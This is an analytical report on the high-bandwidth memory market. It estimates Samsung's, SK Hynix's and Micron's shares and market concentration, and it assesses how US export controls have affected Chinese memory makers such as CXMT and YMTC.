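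HBM4 explains only part of the jump in Samsung's market share in the second quarter. Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled in the third quarter and reached 60% of its HBM revenue, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung's total HBM revenue grew 33% in that quarter. If so, HBM4 made up at most 27% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the second quarter, or about nine points of its 33% market share. Excluding those sales from the market, Samsung's share would still have risen from 21% the quarter before to about 26%. The rest of the jump must come from stronger HBM3E sales at Samsung, weaker sales at SK Hynix or both.

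SK Hynix may not have lost much money by making less HBM. Its finance chief said in October that the 2027 contracts would narrow the profitability gap between HBM and conventional DRAM because of HBM4's higher value, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*. HBM must therefore have been the less profitable of the two, and a falling HBM share would partly reflect a sensible decision to use wafers for the more profitable product.

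### More competition between companies, less between countries

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the 2023 US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. For the second quarter of 2025, Counterpoint's shares give:

**By company: 64² + 15² + 21² = 4,762**

**By country: 79² + 21² = 6,682**

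The shares for the second quarter of 2026 first have to be divided by 1.01 so that they add up to 100%:

**By company: 49.5² + 32.7² + 17.8² ≈ 3,800**

**By country: 82.2² + 17.8² ≈ 7,100**

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. That number rose from 2.1 to 2.6 by company but fell from 1.5 to 1.4 by country, entirely because Micron lost share in the last quarter. Rounding can't explain that drop, since Micron's share fell by at least two points.

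The company figure roughly indicates how much one supplier's failure would hurt an accelerator buyer. A buyer that has qualified both Samsung and SK Hynix can shift orders if one has yield problems. More evenly matched suppliers should also improve a buyer's bargaining position, but for now the shortage gives suppliers the stronger position. SK Hynix has orders for more than twice what it can supply, and both Korean makers have settled their 2027 HBM contracts. Even Nvidia expects memory prices to help push its gross margin down to 71–72% in the fourth quarter, according to 이 (2026), in *[글로벌 이슈K] "엔비디아도 못 피한 원가 압박"···삼성·SK하이닉스, 가격 협상력 커졌다*.

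Some buyers have responded by ordering shorter stacks. The dies in 100 twelve-layer stacks are enough for 150 eight-layer ones, so a buyer can equip more accelerators, but each has less memory unless the dies hold more. Making the extra stacks also takes 50% more base dies and more packaging capacity. SK Hynix says larger-capacity dies will make up much of the difference in memory, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배*. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, cites media reports that Nvidia is mixing in eight-layer stacks and has lowered its bandwidth target for HBM4. A lower target would make it easier for suppliers of slower memory to qualify and reduce the value of Samsung's speed advantage.

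The country figure matters for events that would hit both Korean makers at once, such as a war, a blockade or a change in Korean export policy. Splitting orders between Samsung and SK Hynix doesn't protect buyers against these events. Only buying from Micron, which had 18% of the market, offers that protection.

Counting by factory location leaves South Korea's position almost unchanged:

| Maker | Where it makes the DRAM dies | Where it stacks and packages them |
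|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea | Icheon and Cheongju |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong, South Korea | South Chungcheong province, South Korea |
| Micron | Mainly Hiroshima, Japan, and Taichung, Taiwan | Mainly Taichung; Singapore in preparation |

The American share, however, falls almost to zero. If Micron's 18% were divided equally between Japan and Taiwan, the country index would be about 6,900, slightly lower than the index by ownership. SK Hynix is also adding capacity in South Korea, where it expects its M15X plant in Cheongju to reach full output by the end of 2026.

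### Estimating HBM revenue from export records

Bernstein estimates that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, which would put Samsung ahead for the first time in the current boom. Bernstein based the estimate on the value of HBM exports from each province. It assigned exports from South Chungcheong to Samsung, which packages its HBM there, and exports from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi to SK Hynix, which has its plants there.

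Exports by province don't separate the two companies perfectly, because Samsung also has large memory plants in Gyeonggi. Anything it exports from there in the same category could be counted as SK Hynix's. The category can also include multi-chip packages other than HBM. Both errors would overstate SK Hynix's HBM revenue unless Bernstein corrected for them. In September, Samsung's exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's. Bernstein took this as a sign that Samsung's HBM4 had become more competitive, but 권 points out that Samsung's prices are not four times as high. Cheaper, heavier packages in SK Hynix's figures probably explain much of the gap.

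The estimate could be too high or too low because exports and recorded sales may fall in different quarters. Exports from SK Hynix's provinces nearly doubled between August and September. If July was similar to August, September accounted for about half of the quarter's $7.6 billion, or nearly $130 million a day. The $1.1 billion gap between the companies would equal about nine days of exports at that rate. Malaysia received 22% of all HBM exports in September, and Bernstein believes most of those shipments came from SK Hynix. If some went to a warehouse or a packaging contractor, SK Hynix may have recorded the sale in a different quarter from the export.

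Neither company publishes its HBM revenue, so the ranking can't be determined from their accounts. Samsung reported memory revenue of 140.7 trillion won (about $106 billion) and SK Hynix reported total revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion), converted at the exchange rate 권 uses. The gap in Bernstein's estimates is only 1.0% of Samsung's figure and 1.4% of SK Hynix's.

Bernstein's combined total of $16.3 billion for the two Korean makers looks about right. Micron said in September 2025 that it was earning nearly $2 billion a quarter from HBM. Counterpoint put Micron's share at 21%, so the whole market was then worth about $9.5 billion a quarter. Counterpoint reports that HBM revenue has nearly doubled since, to almost $19 billion by this estimate, which would leave up to $2.7 billion for Micron.

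The growth rates also fit TrendForce's DRAM figures, which 박 (2026) reports in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Bernstein puts SK Hynix's HBM revenue growth at 11%, which would account for less than 5% of the increase in its DRAM revenue, compared with about 18% for Samsung. TrendForce likewise attributes Samsung's higher average price to HBM4 and SK Hynix's to the DRAM it sells to American cloud companies.

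Bernstein and Counterpoint disagree about the second-quarter starting point, however. Bernstein's growth rates imply second-quarter HBM revenue of $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK Hynix, while Counterpoint puts Samsung's share at 33% and SK Hynix's at 50%. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares would still give SK Hynix about 25% more HBM revenue than Samsung in the third quarter.

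Samsung's own statement also suggests that it was not in the lead. The company believes its HBM share has reached the level of its DRAM share, about 38%. At 38%, Samsung would be first only if SK Hynix had less than that, which would leave more than 24% for Micron and any smaller makers. Micron had 18% in the second quarter. 凤凰网 reports that Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027, which suggests that Counterpoint did not think it had already done so. SK Hynix was therefore probably still ahead in the third quarter, though by much less than in the spring. South Korea's share is about the same either way, because both companies are South Korean.

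### Forecasts for 2027

UBS, a Swiss bank, forecasts that Samsung will ship 41% of HBM bits in 2027 and SK Hynix 39%. Samsung's two-point lead is small for a forecast of this kind, and it is in bits, not revenue. If Micron shipped the remaining 20%, the concentration index in bits would be about 3,600 by company and 6,800 by country.

With the 2027 contracts settled, the ranking will depend mainly on how much each maker can deliver and when Nvidia needs it. SK Hynix expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both its shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026. Samsung plans to start mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and expand it in the second. It also says HBM4E and HBM5 will have larger dies and need more wiring steps, so each wafer will produce fewer of them.

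## Export controls and China's memory makers

US export controls have not stopped China's memory makers from growing, but China still can't make enough HBM for its own AI accelerators. It is hard to say how much of that shortage is due to the controls, because Chinese companies also started making HBM years after their rivals.

### What the rules restrict

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, took the four measures that matter most for memory.

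| Date | Measure | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on chipmaking tools | US tools for plants in China that make DRAM at 18 nanometres or less, or NAND with at least 128 layers |
| December 2022 | Entity Listing of YMTC | Everything covered by US export rules |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more tools | HBM stacks for Chinese companies, and more of the tools for making advanced chips |
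| August 2025 | End of waivers for foreign-owned plants | US tools for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China |

Under the first measure, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that it will refuse licences for Chinese-owned plants and decides case by case for those owned by multinationals (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Americans also need a licence to support production at the restricted plants.

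The 18-nanometre limit refers to half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeating lines in the memory array. Makers could get around it by using more compact cells or stacking dies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) therefore replaced it with two tests. DRAM now counts as advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A 16-gigabit die of 75 mm² is below the density threshold, at 0.21 gigabits per square millimetre, but a stack of four exceeds it, at about 0.85.

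The same rule requires a licence to send HBM to China if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that limit, which a 100 mm² stack would reach at 200 GB/s, about a tenth of HBM4's minimum speed. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial if the buyer is a Chinese company. HBM inside an accelerator falls under the rules for accelerators, so China also gets HBM when the US government lets it buy accelerators such as Nvidia's H200.

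BIS found that Chinese companies had kept buying tools made outside the United States, so the 2024 rule also covers foreign tools that contain a chip made with American technology. Almost all modern tools do, but Japan, the Netherlands and some other allies are exempt. AI Frontiers reports that Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell China older models of immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers.

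### CXMT and YMTC are on different lists

YMTC has been on the Entity List since 16 December 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) attributes the listing to the risk that YMTC would pass American goods to listed companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. Suppliers need a licence to send YMTC anything covered by US export rules, and BIS refuses applications by default.

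CXMT is on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The list does not control exports. The Pentagon added CXMT in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). The listing bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with CXMT and may deter banks, suppliers and customers. More restrictions could take effect from June 2027.

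CXMT sued to get off the list in August 2026, saying it makes DRAM for civilian and commercial use. The phone maker Xiaomi won its own removal in a US court in 2021. A win for CXMT would help its reputation but wouldn't give it access to restricted tools.

CXMT does not appear to be on the Entity List. According to AI Frontiers, it was not listed as of February 2026, and Reuters' late-October article *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) mentions limits on its equipment but no listing. AI Frontiers attributes the omission partly to Japanese lobbying on behalf of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China. BIS reportedly considered listing CXMT in 2025 but seems to have dropped the idea during trade talks.

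Because CXMT is not on the Entity List, the controls on it depend mostly on what each plant makes. BIS treats each building as a separate facility unless production runs across connected buildings. A CXMT plant that makes only older DRAM could therefore buy American equipment that YMTC can't get for any of its plants.

### Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China

The United States at first exempted Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China from its export controls on chipmaking tools, but it ended the exemption in August 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) announced that the bureau would license tools to keep the plants running but did not intend to license expansions or upgrades. At the end of the year, both companies received annual licences for 2026 that limit quantities, according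 to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*.

Samsung and SK Hynix are nevertheless upgrading their Chinese NAND plants and increasing equipment spending there through 2027, according to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool* (2026). Samsung said it was working closely with Washington on its upgrades, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). BIS may be applying its policy less strictly than it announced, or the companies may be relying on tools from other countries.

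Expansion has proved harder. According to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), SK Hynix asked for American tools to fill empty space at its NAND plant in Dalian, and by early November BIS had neither approved nor formally refused the request. The two sides were also still negotiating the plant's 2027 maintenance licence. These decisions affect China's share of production by plant location, but not by ownership.

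### Output has kept growing

CXMT's bit output is very unlikely to have fallen, although TrendForce expected in February 2025 that the controls would cut it. CXMT's revenue grew 7.1-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the industry's DDR revenue grew sixfold. If the industry sold at least as many bits of DDR as before, and CXMT's prices rose no faster than average, CXMT must have shipped at least 18% more bits. A shift towards expensive server memory could explain some of the difference in revenue growth, but CXMT also reports higher sales volumes.

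TrendForce could still be right in a weaker sense, since CXMT might have grown even faster without the controls. Output figures alone can't show whether it would have.

YMTC has also grown, despite being under stricter controls than CXMT. It shipped about 50% more bits in 2026 than in 2025, three years after its Entity Listing. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly agreed to license its patents, according to Downing (2026), in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*. YMTC makes memory cells and control circuits on separate wafers and bonds them together, and China has drafted a rule that would require a licence to export this kind of bonding technology. The Korean makers may want the patents mainly to avoid lawsuits, but that would still mean they expect to need technology YMTC developed.

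The controls have hurt NAND less, perhaps partly because NAND makers increase density mostly by adding layers, which depends on etching and thin-film deposition. Zakaria considers Chinese toolmakers much closer to their foreign rivals in both than in lithography.

### How far CXMT's HBM can go without EUV

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a chip. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so CXMT uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Zakaria argued in late 2025 that CXMT could probably produce HBM4 with DUV machines but would struggle with HBM4E.

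His argument starts with the DRAM dies. CXMT was then using the 1z process, which is good enough for HBM up to HBM3. The next three processes are 1α, 1β and 1γ, which the Korean makers call 1a, 1b and 1c. DUV machines can print finer patterns by repeating the patterning several times, though this adds steps and defects. Micron made DRAM without EUV through 1β, so CXMT probably can too. 1β is good enough for HBM4.

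Micron began using EUV at 1γ, but only for one layer. Zakaria cites estimates that EUV improves yields on advanced processes by about 3–5% and removes 20–30% of the steps. Those figures suggest that making DRAM without EUV would be expensive but possible. A company with state support and desperate customers might accept the cost, so the lack of EUV is a weaker constraint than it first appears.

The base die is a bigger obstacle. For HBM4, CXMT could use a 12-nanometre logic process or, as Micron does, a DRAM process. Zakaria estimates that using a DRAM process would reduce bandwidth by about 10%. HBM4E needs a more advanced logic process to be competitive, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has very poor yields on processes more advanced than 7 nanometres. TSMC could probably supply base dies legally, but experts told Zakaria that it might refuse for political reasons.

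The main obstacle to bonding is inexperience, since the controls did not cover HBM bonding machines when Zakaria wrote. CXMT was reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method of heating the whole stack at once. Some experts expected CXMT's HBM3 yield to stay below 40% until the second half of 2026.

CXMT has since moved on to HBM3E. Reuters reported that it had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned to begin limited production by the end of December 2026. Two unnamed people put its yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Neither company has confirmed these figures.

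At those yields, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK Hynix for each one that works. The gap per layer may be much smaller. If the stacks have 12 layers and all the losses come from stacking, a 25% yield means each layer succeeds about 89% of the time, and a 70% yield means about 97%. Raising CXMT's success rate per layer to 95% would more than double its output of working stacks, so its yields could improve quickly once it finds the main faults.

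CXMT's HBM3E fits Zakaria's view that 1z DRAM is good enough only for HBM3, though it can't confirm or refute his main prediction because it comes before HBM4. One of Reuters' sources said that it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests, as one would expect if CXMT had built it from dies at or near that limit, but an immature design could have the same result. CXMT's speed is more surprising. It was making HBM2 in late 2025 and had HBM3E samples with customers about a year later, though it has yet to show that it can make HBM3E in quantity.

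### How many accelerators Chinese HBM could equip

AI Frontiers estimated in February 2026 that Chinese makers could produce about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, mostly HBM3, enough for 600,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100. It assumed eight stacks per accelerator and that 70% of the packaged accelerators would work:

**600,000 × 8 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 6.9 million stacks**

The 7 million must therefore be stacks. Seven million individual DRAM dies would make at most 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for only about 77,000 working accelerators.

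The 70% figure accounts for losses when the accelerator is packaged, not losses in making the HBM. At a 40% HBM yield, Chinese makers would have to start 17.5 million stacks to get 7 million good ones, or 28 million at a 25% yield. AI Frontiers called its estimate highly uncertain, and it may well be too high, since CXMT was planning only limited production of HBM3E for the end of the year.

Imported stacks have mattered more so far. Chinese companies, mainly Huawei, reportedly stockpiled 13 million Samsung stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect. They bought 7 million of these in the last month, after BIS had announced the rule. AI Frontiers calculates that the stockpile is enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators:

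**13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million accelerators**

This leaves out the packaging losses that AI Frontiers applied to Chinese production. At the same 70% yield, the stockpile would equip about 1.1 million accelerators. Even under AI Frontiers' optimistic forecast, Chinese makers would need nearly two years to produce as many stacks as the stockpile holds.

The stockpile has not prevented a shortage. Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers have raised accelerator prices by 20–50% as memory costs have risen, according to Reuters. Some companies buy HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the usual price. CXMT's willingness to produce HBM3E at such low yields also suggests that its customers have few alternatives.

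### Why it is hard to isolate the effect of the controls

Several other things changed at the same time as the controls, and they affect the evidence in different ways.

- **Stockpiled tools** delay the effect. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. Growth before then says little about what will happen when CXMT needs more machines.
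- **State funding** can keep factories growing when their costs would otherwise make expansion unprofitable. Some of that money would have come without the controls, and some may be a response to them.
- **The memory shortage** has made Chinese DRAM very profitable. CXMT can use those profits to pay for low-yield HBM production that it might not have attempted in a weaker market.
- **Chinese toolmakers** have improved. Zakaria put China's self-reliance at about 15% for advanced etching and 5–10% for deposition, with both rising quickly. The controls probably helped these companies find customers, so their progress is partly an effect of the controls and not a separate cause.

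Only YMTC seems to be on the Entity List, but comparing it with CXMT doesn't isolate the effect of export controls, because the two companies make different products with different tools, and DRAM prices have behaved differently from NAND prices. A better test would compare the tools CXMT planned to buy with those it received, but companies don't publish those records.

The evidence that export controls have had an effect is stronger for HBM than for total output. The 2024 rule cut Chinese companies off from a product they had been buying by the million, and they now pay much more for what they can find. HBM has become scarce elsewhere too, but the rule very likely affected Chinese supply. The effect on CXMT's own technology is less clear, since low yields are common for a company making its first modern HBM.

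### The case for tighter controls

AI Frontiers argues that China's HBM shortage makes each remaining gap in the controls valuable to China. It calls for BIS to put CXMT on the Entity List and for allies to stop servicing the lithography machines already in China. It also recommends restricting tools for hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly and may become essential for taller stacks. It says new rules should come with little warning, because Chinese buyers had time to stockpile before the last ones.

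The servicing ban is probably the strongest of these proposals because it would affect machines that CXMT already has. It would also be one of the hardest to carry out because it depends on the Dutch government. An Entity Listing would have less effect while CXMT still has spare tools, and Japanese suppliers might remain exempt. AI Frontiers responds that Washington could withdraw Japan's exemption as a last resort, though this would do some damage to relations with an ally whose help it needs on other controls.

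Tighter controls on CXMT could also reduce the supply of ordinary memory. CXMT has about 9% of DRAM revenue, and slowing its growth would prolong high prices for phones, PCs and servers. Supporters of tighter controls can reply that BIS could target the tools specific to HBM and spare most conventional DRAM, but this would be hard because the same production lines make the dies for both.

### The case against them

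Critics argue that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency by forcing customers to buy from Chinese suppliers. CXMT's HBM3E supports this view. It will probably cost more and perform worse than comparable foreign products, yet Chinese designers are testing it because they can't get enough of anything better. Their orders will give CXMT the production experience it needs to improve.

BIS replies that China had been trying to build an independent chip industry for decades before the controls. This is good evidence that the controls did not create the ambition, but they could still have sped it up. BIS's 2024 rule describes China responding to the restrictions by building alternative suppliers and funding toolmakers. The controls may well hold back Chinese HBM for several years and leave China with stronger suppliers afterwards. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how much the delay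 matters for military and AI competition.

The other main objection is that the controls worsen the memory shortage. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, had planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York, partly with income from an expanded Dalian plant. It dropped the plan in December 2026 after the delays over Dalian, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The controls seem to have prevented this investment in the United States as well as limiting output in China. But one source also blamed a slowdown in the NAND market, and the plants would have taken years to add supply.

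HBM stacks that Samsung can't sell to Huawei can go to other customers, so the ban should ease the HBM shortage outside China and worsen it inside. The ban may also reduce the supply of conventional DRAM if CXMT moves wafers to HBM. Micron needs three wafers of HBM to produce as many bits as one wafer of DDR5. If Micron's yields are near 70% and CXMT's are 25%, CXMT would need more than eight.
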